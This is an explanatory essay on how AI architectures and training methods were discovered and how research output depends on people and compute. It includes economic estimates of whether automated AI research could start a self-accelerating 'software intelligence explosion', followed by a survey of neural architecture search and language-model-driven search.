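The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued in 1922 that many inventions become almost inevitable once a society has the necessary ingredients. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* lists 148 that two or more people made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). In 1961 Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He thought many discoveries have only one known finder because the others stopped work when they read the announcement.

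Merton's argument is hard to refute. If two people made a discovery independently, that supports him, and if only one did, he can say that others would have. The lists also leave out discoveries that could have been made but weren't.

A simple calculation by the historian Derek de Solla Price shows why that omission matters. Suppose 1,000 discoveries are possible in some period and each attracts an average of one successful finder, at random. The number with exactly k finders should then be about 1,000 × e⁻¹ / k!. Merton had studied 264 multiple discoveries, and their numbers come close to this pattern:

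| Independent finders | Expected out of 1,000 | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

So even with a long list of multiple discoveries, people may have missed more than a third of what they could have found. The excess in the bottom row suggests that some discoveries are easier than others, a difference the calculation ignores.

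The same model gives the chance that at least one other person would have made a discovery if its finder had not. That chance is 63 per cent if discoveries have an average of one finder, and 95 per cent if they have an average of three. This supports Christiano's argument about crowded fields, because more researchers make another finder more likely. But nobody knows the average for neural network architectures, and researchers who read the same papers may all overlook the same thing.

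The near rivals to attention and residual connections suggest an average above one for those two cases. ConvS2S is weaker evidence in the Transformer's case, because it shows that another team had the same goal but not that they would have reached the same answer.

### The Bitter Lesson and the hardware lottery

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computation, chiefly search and learning, win in the long run. He wrote that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while but then holds progress back, and that simpler methods overtake these systems as computers get cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the same lesson as one of the main themes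 in the development of the Transformer.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days that people had designed the general methods too. His example was the convolutional network, the type AlexNet belongs to. People designed its structure so that it can recognise an object anywhere in a picture without having to learn the object separately at every position. The Transformer also supports his reply, since developing it took a team of eight and a lot of rebuilding.

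The two positions are compatible if we separate insight about a subject, such as grammar or chess, from insight about how to use computers. Sutton's examples count against relying on insight about a subject, but insight about how to use computers was central to the Transformer. In *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch, Shazeer says his frustration with LSTMs was mainly computational. Modern chips do arithmetic quickly but move data slowly. A chip that multiplies one vector by a matrix spends 99 per cent of its time reading the matrix from memory, so it has to process many examples at once. A Transformer makes this easier by processing a whole sequence together.

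In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the chips and software of its time, and not because it is the best idea. The basic method for training deep networks was available by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to it. Progress sped up once researchers could use graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games. In one of her examples, a 2012 experiment in recognising cats used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

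Mixture-of-experts fits her account well, because its branching did not suit the chips that suited everything else. By the same reasoning, the Transformer may have succeeded partly because it runs well on graphics chips. That speed would not itself affect an efficiency gain measured in FLOP, which counts operations regardless of how fast they run. But researchers can run fewer trials of a slow design, so they improve it less.

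If Hooker is right, the order of discovery depends on hardware as well as on ideas. Then individual insight seems less decisive for the ideas that succeeded, but some better ideas may have failed for lack of a suitable chip.

### How much compute did innovations take?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI asked whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting access to compute. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who charted GPT-3's error.) He listed 36 innovations used to train two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every network in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

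| Innovation | Year | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides a network's memory needs among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1,440 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | No estimate |
| DeepSeekMoE, a form of mixture-of-experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | No estimate |
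| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | No estimate |

The figures are approximate. The Transformer paper estimates that each of its two largest training runs used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so either run alone slightly exceeds Barnett's total.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of compute. Most of these are more efficient ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors could check the result without training a whole network, though they often needed a large cluster. Among the other 27, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. The training compute of notable models grew faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so the experiments behind a typical innovation have become smaller relative to the models that use it.

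Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if regulators had limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. He concluded that such caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His table supports a less optimistic view of how much innovation is possible with little compute. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP, somewhat below GPT-2's total, allows 18 of the 36 innovations. These include 15 of the 22 from before 2023 but only three of the 14 since then, all three of which are ways of dividing training among many chips. Limits on total compute and on hardware also block different innovations, so a combined limit of 10²¹ FLOP and eight H100s would leave only about 12 of the 36.

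However, the amount of compute researchers used doesn't show how much they needed. Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. DeepSeek had enough compute to test its form of mixture-of-experts in large networks, and a large test persuades other developers, but the idea may have shown promise in a small test. But a small test can miss an innovation whose gain grows with scale, as the gain from the Chinchilla correction did.

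Barnett's count also gives a rough idea of who innovates. He classes seven of the 36 innovations in these models as academic, including AdamW, RMSNorm and FlashAttention, and the rest as industrial. Universities have contributed important ideas with limited resources. Companies' larger share may partly reflect a bias towards citing their own work, since five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 were DeepSeek's own.

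### Insight, resources and the ideas nobody remembers

For the best-known architectures, the experiments were small enough that compute alone cannot explain who succeeded. Many groups could have run a 10¹⁹ FLOP experiment in 2015, and Google had far more than the eight chips the Transformer team used. The successful teams had a good diagnosis of the problem, skilled engineers and the persistence to continue after a disappointing first result. This favours Yudkowsky's view that important work can happen where few people are looking. But most of the teams had close rivals and built on recent work, and Shazeer told The Batch that his new ideas mostly build on old ones. The evidence that any one person was irreplaceable is therefore weak.

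Noam Shazeer's record is a reason to take individual skill seriously. He contributed to the Transformer, large-scale mixture-of-experts, the Switch Transformer and SwiGLU. If discovery depended only on the right conditions, we might expect the credit to be spread more widely. But his position at Google also gave him better hardware and colleagues than most researchers had, and four successes aren't enough to separate the effect of his skill from the effect of those advantages.

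It also contains little about the failures. Shazeer recalls wasting a lot of time in his first years in deep learning on methods that could never have worked, because they used computers inefficiently. Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers, so his totals leave out the abandoned projects and early attempts behind each success. If including these raised the compute used to develop the Transformer a hundredfold, the total would be 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a third of a typical training run for a notable model in 2023, but more than most university groups could have used in 2017.

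A history that covers only successful architectures also makes good judgement look easier than it was. Uszkoreit was right to persist, but we don't know how many researchers persisted just as stubbornly with ideas that failed. Most of the published changes that Narang and colleagues tested didn't help, though each had seemed promising enough for someone to write a paper about it.

Some of the failures may also be temporary. In 2010, a historian could reasonably have described mixture-of-experts as a clever idea from 1991 that had found little use in large neural networks.

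## Estimating how research output depends on people and compute

Economists use a production function, an equation that relates research output to its inputs, to estimate how much faster discoveries would come if a laboratory doubled its researchers or its chips, which case histories can't show. Forecasters use such an equation to judge the plausibility of a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster on a roughly fixed stock of hardware. The equation also matters when extrapolating past progress, because a steady trend may depend on research effort that has grown every year.

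### One number for diminishing returns

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in a whole economy. Applied to algorithms, it is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research input per year, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next one. If β is 0.5, an algorithm that is four times as efficient takes twice as much work to improve by another 1 per cent. The exponent λ measures the effect of doing more research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41 per cent more, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

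The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. As long as research input grows at a steady rate, efficiency doubles r times each time cumulative input (all the research done so far) doubles.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input rises in proportion to A. Take a field whose past research adds up to one unit and whose current input is one unit a year. For simplicity, we hold the yearly input constant until each doubling of cumulative input is complete. The first doubling takes one unit of research and therefore one year. The second takes two units, but the field now does 2^r units a year, so it lasts 2/2^r years. The third takes four units at 4^r units a year, so it lasts 4/4^r years.

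| r | Efficiency after one doubling of input | After two doublings | Years for the first doubling | For the second | For the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 2× | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2× | 4× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4× | 16× | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When r is 0.5, the work grows faster than the workforce and progress slows down. When r is 1, the two grow at the same rate. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into two years, so the equation must stop being true before then. Forecasters therefore treat 1 as the threshold for a self-accelerating loop.

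Gains in efficiency are an uncertain guide to growth in the research workforce. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill note that research input rises in exact proportion to A only if A measures how efficiently AI systems run. Most estimates measure how efficiently developers can train them. Better training also makes systems more capable, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable system is worth. Even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would presumably contribute very little to research. The equation also sets no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, although researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

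### A steady trend with a growing workforce

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is Moore's law. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for four decades, but only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

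Even so, r is well above 1 for chips. An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings, and density doubled about 20 times over forty years, so r is nearly 5. For the whole US economy, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues put it at about 0.32. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a given increase in research produced far more progress in chips. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if enough people work in parallel and share what they learn.

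The same reasoning applies to algorithms. Suppose r is 1 and both research input and efficiency have tripled every year for a long time. Cumulative input is then 1.5 times last year's input. If annual input stays at last year's level, cumulative input grows 1.67-fold, 1.4-fold and 1.29-fold over the next three years. Efficiency grows by the same factors because r is 1. A forecaster who extends the threefold trend would be badly wrong within two years, even though researchers were working as hard as ever and ideas had not suddenly run out.

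### Estimates for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for several kinds of software. For four of them, the only data on improvement was an average rate. The paper measures input by counting distinct authors with papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
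|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

For reinforcement learning, efficiency means needing less experience to learn a task, not less compute. All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for satisfiability excludes values below 1.

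One growth rate per field is very little data for an equation with three unknowns. The team therefore used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the evidence. The starting range for r ran from about 0.03 to 37.5, so the single observation narrowed it considerably, but the result depends heavily on that observation. For satisfiability, the two-year doubling time combines the usual doubling time for hardware with one paper's judgment that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Grace's earlier report found gains of only 5 to 15 per cent a year in competitions between satisfiability solvers. At those rates, the simple ratio of output growth to input growth would fall from 4.2 to between 0.6 and 1.7.

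Chess provides much better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers have tracked its strength closely since 2013, and Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform. Their estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be slightly above 1.

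If Erdil and colleagues had simply divided efficiency's growth rate of 55 per cent a year by testing's 23 per cent, they would have got an r of 2.4, nearly three times their estimate. That shortcut works when both quantities grow steadily, but testing did not. The record also contains a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues had to choose a statistical model that allows sudden jumps, and simulations of the fitted model still rarely produced one as large. So although an estimate of r can average over a major change of method, it can't be used to predict when the next one will come.

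### Whose research counts?

It is hard to tell which research contributed to a given improvement. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study, but they couldn't assemble a measure of all the relevant research, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The same problem arises with neural networks. Language models use residual connections, which came from work on images, so a count of papers on language leaves that work out.

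The estimate of r depends on which research is counted as input. A new speciality starts with few researchers and grows fast, while the wider field around it grows more slowly. For the same progress, a measure that covers only the speciality therefore shows faster growth in input and gives a lower r than a broader one. For this reason, Ho and Whitfill think that adding academic research to the figures for AI companies would raise the estimate.

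Even a long record may not be enough to show that research effort affects progress. In the US productivity data, research input and productivity rose together so smoothly (their correlation is 0.974) that 66 yearly observations give only about as much information as three for estimating β and λ separately. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that more research had no effect on the rate of progress. They don't believe λ is zero, but they conclude that the reasons for rejecting it must come from outside the data. They also cite critics who found that the results of Bloom and colleagues, particularly on Moore's law, change when research input is measured in other reasonable ways.

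For Stockfish, a λ of zero fits significantly worse (p = 0.004), because testing rose and fell enough to reveal an effect. But volunteers might run more tests because the program is improving quickly, rather than the other way around. Smooth records are the easiest to extrapolate from, but they are the least useful for finding out what produced the progress.

Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models, again using paper counts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that their central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language range from 1.2 to 1.9. The intervals are wide, and for some fields the exponent on research input was above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ho and Whitfill call that unrealistic, but hope the ratio is more reliable than its parts.

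### Experiment compute as a second input

Paper counts also leave out the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a separate estimate from OpenAI's growth after late 2022. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while they took algorithmic efficiency in the field to be growing 3-fold. They guessed that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what a laboratory spends on research, and weighted the two inputs accordingly. In natural logarithms, that gives

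r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just under the threshold, but the threshold rises once compute is an input. During a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips hardly does. With a weight of two-thirds on experiment compute (K) and one-third on labour (L), research effort is proportional to K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), so doubling L alone raises effort by only 26 per cent. Progress would then keep accelerating only if r were above 3, and none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is close to that.

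That formula assumes that researchers and compute can replace each other to a particular degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a firm raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments better. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon lack the compute to run experiments.

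The table shows what this means for a laboratory that gives the two inputs equal weight:

| σ | Compute per researcher after wages double relative to compute | Research effort with 100 times the researchers and the same compute | Limit with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4× | 30× | None |
| 1 | 2× | 10× | None |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in staff raises research output almost as much as an infinite increase would. The loop then stalls for any β above zero. It could accelerate only if each improvement made the next one easier, and in that case human researchers would eventually cause an explosion by themselves.

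### Two specifications, opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025) were the first to try to estimate σ for leading AI laboratories, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips, and compute. They checked how much each firm's compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

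Their baseline version uses raw compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58. When compute became cheaper, the laboratories bought much more of it per employee, which is what we would expect if compute could replace labour.

The other version of the model assumes that researchers have to test ideas in networks close to the size of the best current ones. The input is then the number of such experiments a firm can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. Training runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages. Yet the firms spent a growing share of their money on compute as that price rose, so they probably couldn't do without the experiments. In this version σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.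 A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

So the same data can produce a σ that allows an explosion or one that rules it out. Which estimate to use depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu show that reducing the compute per experiment by a fixed factor doesn't change σ or the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers became steadily better at extrapolating from small tests, the shortage of compute would ease.

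Neither estimate is strong evidence, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 per cent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio were constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. The frontier version is especially sensitive to such changes, because assuming a constant ratio means that the number of experiments each firm could run never changes in the data.

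The baseline estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies that people and compute are complements.

Barnett's list of innovations gives some indirect evidence against the frontier version. If ideas had always required near-frontier tests, the compute behind a typical innovation should have grown about as fast as the compute used in training runs, but it grew more slowly. However, the most recent innovations on his list used a lot of compute, and Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. The correct specification is probably somewhere between the two, which still leaves both answers possible.

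Labour may run short as well as compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that complement each other, some of which only humans can do. In this model, better AI increases the research each chip can do and shrinks the share of human-only tasks. Progress depends on how quickly that share shrinks, as well as on how many copies of the AI a data centre can run. The model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiment compute.

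### How scale-dependent gains inflate r

Experiment compute limits how many ideas a laboratory can test. Training compute can limit progress separately, because it determines how much a scale-dependent idea helps once someone has found it. The models described so far have no term for this second effect, so they attribute all algorithmic progress to research, including the part that came from using old discoveries in larger training runs. That makes the numerator of r too large for a loop in which chips stay fixed.

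Davidson (2026) works through the correction with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it uses new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gain appears to be about 3×. But the company also tripled its training compute, which it could not do during a software intelligence explosion.

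It should therefore train another model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. In the example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. Because r compares growth rates, the correction uses the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm of 2.5 is 76 per cent of the logarithm of 3.33, the unrounded gain before the correction, so an r of 1.3 would fall to just under 1.

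Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the bias is small in practice. He guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months, and training compute grows little between measurements. If the threefold growth in his example and the change in methods had come in three equal steps, with a measurement after each, the overstatement would shrink by roughly two-thirds under the formula for scale-dependent gains.

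His invented numbers also favour the objection. By the same formula, they imply that the scaling line for one year's new methods is 26 per cent steeper than the previous year's, whereas in Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the entire move from the LSTM to the modern Transformer made the line 39 per cent steeper. If the slope normally changes less in a year than it does in his example, the correction is smaller too.

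But this defence applies to the companies' private measurements, which outsiders don't have. The published estimates of r rely on trends over many years, during which training compute grew greatly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain was 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets but about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is 37 per cent of the larger, and reducing an r of 1.9 in the same proportion would give 0.7. This overcorrects, because a software intelligence explosion would begin with today's large budgets, where scale-dependent methods are already valuable. Still, it shows that the size of the bias depends on the interval between measurements. Davidson asks companies to publish the constant-compute comparison, which would settle the matter better than arguing about the right correction.

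Davidson had been more worried two and a half months earlier, in his September essay for Forethought on data bottlenecks. He suggested there that progress might be half as fast with constant training compute. That would halve r, which he wrote "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving the range of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, all of which is below 1.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI takes the bottleneck more seriously. He accepts that the older estimates of r were too low in one respect, because they assumed 3-fold progress a year and his best guess is now 10-fold. That change alone would roughly double r, since ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. But he thinks the same estimates are drastically too high because they ignore the growth of training compute. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, though not impossible. He puts the chance of software improving by five orders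 of magnitude in a year at about 15 per cent.

Davidson's correction removes the effect of larger training runs from past gains. Ho disagrees with Davidson about more than the arithmetic. He doubts that researchers could keep finding large gains without larger runs, since people already have every reason to look for such gains. But he admits that a vast number of very capable AI researchers might succeed where people have not.

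*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests caution about his inference, because researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to grow. They had little incentive to perfect a method for a budget that would soon be obsolete. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement. The historical record can't show how well that would work, because budgets grew throughout the period it covers.

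### Putting the feedback loop together

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in September 2026 to identify what outsiders would have to measure. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They set it to 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
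2. The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which builds on the common scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and get a value of 6.5. In other words, a gain of about 17 per cent in efficiency raises the index by one point.
3. The effect of capability on research. This is the proportion by which one more point on the index raises research effort, and they have almost no direct evidence about it.

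With the first two values, the third must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point, for the loop to sustain itself. For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. They add that the effect per point has probably been rising.

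This conclusion depends on the disputed rate of progress. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and nothing else changed, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. If scale dependence halved the return instead, the threshold would rise to 31 per cent. Research input may also have grown faster than threefold recently, because companies now use much more compute to run AI systems that write code for their own research. That would lower the return. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers matter, most of which are held by the companies.

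Even a loop that passes the test may pass it only for a while. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they made that process infinitely efficient, total efficiency would only double. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its use. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts" to be common, since AI systems will probably speed up research most where results are easy to check.

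Other loops could strengthen the process. Better AI systems earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the systems further. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek developed the general theory in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (April 2026). Davidson's November essay cites it among the models in which r determines the outcome. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, the paper builds a matrix of how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other and finds its largest eigenvalue, which measures the loops' combined strength. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1.

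An invented example shows how weak feedback loops can combine. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up further software improvement by 0.7 per cent and a company's acquisition of chips by 0.4 per cent. Suppose also that a 1 per cent increase in chips speeds up software improvement by 0.5 per cent and the acquisition of more chips by 0.6 per cent. Neither software nor chips could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 and 0.6 are both below 1, but they can together, because the matrix of these four effects has a largest eigenvalue of 1.1. A loop that includes chips would still run more slowly than one confined to software, because factories and power stations take time to build.

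## Testing whether automated search can do without human insight

If a machine could find better neural networks by trying enough of them, compute could replace much of the human insight behind past progress. Researchers have tested this idea since 2016, first with search programs that had no built-in knowledge of neural networks and later with language models trained on the research literature.

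A convincing test has to meet three conditions:

1. The machine finds an architecture or training change that people had not already found.
2. The gain holds in networks much larger than those used in the search.
3. The search space, meaning the set of designs the machine can propose, does not already contain the answer in all but name.

Noam Shazeer's comparison of gated layers shows why the search space matters. Once he had listed five gated versions, a program could have trained them all and picked the best, but writing the list was the inventive step. A fair test also compares the automated search with random choices from the same space. If random choices do equally well, whoever designed the space deserves most of the credit.

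Machines can contribute by tuning (finding better values for known settings), recombining (joining known parts in a new way) or originating (introducing a part or principle that nobody supplied). The boundaries between these are blurred. The Transformer was largely a recombination of recent parts, so we shouldn't dismiss a machine's discovery just because its parts were familiar.

### Neural architecture search

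Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google set the pattern in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method works like this:

1. A small recurrent network, called the controller, writes out a design one choice at a time, such as the size and number of filters in each layer.
2. A computer builds that network, trains it and measures its accuracy on images held back from training.
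3. The accuracy serves as a reward. The controller's parameters shift so that it makes the choices in high-scoring designs more often.
4. The cycle repeats thousands of times.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le trained 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, using 800 graphics chips. The search took 28 days, according to a follow-up paper from the same group. If each chip managed a trillion useful operations a second, the search used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly fifty times what Peter Barnett counted for the experiments in the Transformer paper. The best network had an error rate of 3.65 per cent, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best comparable human design.

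Zoph and Le also searched for a replacement for the LSTM's memory cell. Their search space held about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, and the best cell they found set a record on Penn Treebank. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018), Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom automatically tuned the ordinary LSTM and found that it did better than the newer cell. Seven months after Zoph and Le released their paper, the Transformer team introduced a design without recurrence. Zoph and Le's search could not have found the Transformer, because every design in their search space was a recurrent cell.

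In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the search procedure itself contributed by drawing designs at random from the spaces used by DARTS, a leading method. To save compute, they trained one large network whose parts all the candidates shared. On Penn Treebank, random search did slightly better than DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse, with an average error of 2.85 per cent against 2.76. The people who designed these spaces had already excluded most bad networks, so even a random choice was usually good.

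Searching a narrow space of designs can still be useful. EfficientNet-b0, the last model to set a record in Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, came from an architecture search and accounted for about 16 per cent of the 44-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. But its main building block came from MobileNet v2, a human design, and the search mostly set the number and size of the blocks.

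### Searches that started from the Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le, 2019) replaced the controller with evolution. The program kept a population of designs, copied the better ones with random changes, and discarded the worse ones. It trained about 15,000 candidates, stopping most of them early. The best design added convolutions and parallel branches to the Transformer. It matched the large version of the original Transformer on English-to-German translation quality with 37.6 per cent fewer parameters.

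The search space contained about 10¹¹⁵ designs, but the population began with copies of the Transformer. When the team started with random designs instead, the results were clearly worse. The winning design did not become standard. Narang, Chung and colleagues tested it in their comparison of Transformer changes at Google, and its loss was no lower than the baseline's.

So and five colleagues, including Shazeer, gave evolution more freedom in *Primer* (2021). They let it rearrange the basic mathematical operations in the program that defines a Transformer, instead of choosing among ready-made layers. Two of the changes it found accounted for most of the gain:

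- squaring the output of the ReLU activation function, and
- adding a small convolution after each of the three projections that prepare the inputs to attention.

At about 500 million parameters, Primer reached the same loss as the team's baseline with a quarter of the compute. At 1.9 billion parameters, it matched a GPT-3-style Transformer on several tasks with about a third of the compute. The team reported that the advantage grew with training compute.

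Of the early searches, this comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Nobody had listed "square the ReLU" as an option for the search to try, and the gain persisted after a large increase in scale. Squared ReLU is also the "different activation function" in one of the biggest steps of the nanoGPT speedrun, and Nvidia used it in its Nemotron-4 models. But few large models adopted the complete Primer design. People also did a good deal of the work after the search, testing its many changes separately and keeping the two that mattered most.

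A search for training rules had a similar outcome. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Xiangning Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues at Google evolved short programs that turn errors into parameter adjustments. People then simplified the best program into Lion, an optimizer that needs less memory than Adam-type methods. MosaicML used Lion to train its MPT-7B language model. The rule takes only a few lines to write, yet people had not settled on it before. Most developers kept using AdamW, however, and the speedrun's later optimizer gain came from Muon, which people designed.

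### Language models as the search program

Newer systems use a language model to propose the changes. The model takes a program, writes an edit and receives the resulting score. Because it can write arbitrary code, nobody has to list the options in advance. But the model was trained on much of the published research, so it is harder to tell whether a successful edit is new or comes from earlier work.

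Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) improves programs that a computer can score. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), by Yixiu Liu, Yang Nan and colleagues, presents ASI-Arch, a system that designs attention layers. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), by Bingchen Zhao, Despoina Magka and colleagues, tests whether agents can reproduce the human records on the nanoGPT speedrun. Karpathy's autoresearch project (2026) has an agent repeatedly edit the code that trains a small language model.

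| System | What it can change | Compute | Gain | Largest scale tested | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Any code that people mark as open to change | No total published | 1% off Gemini's training time | Gemini's own training | A starting program and a scoring program |
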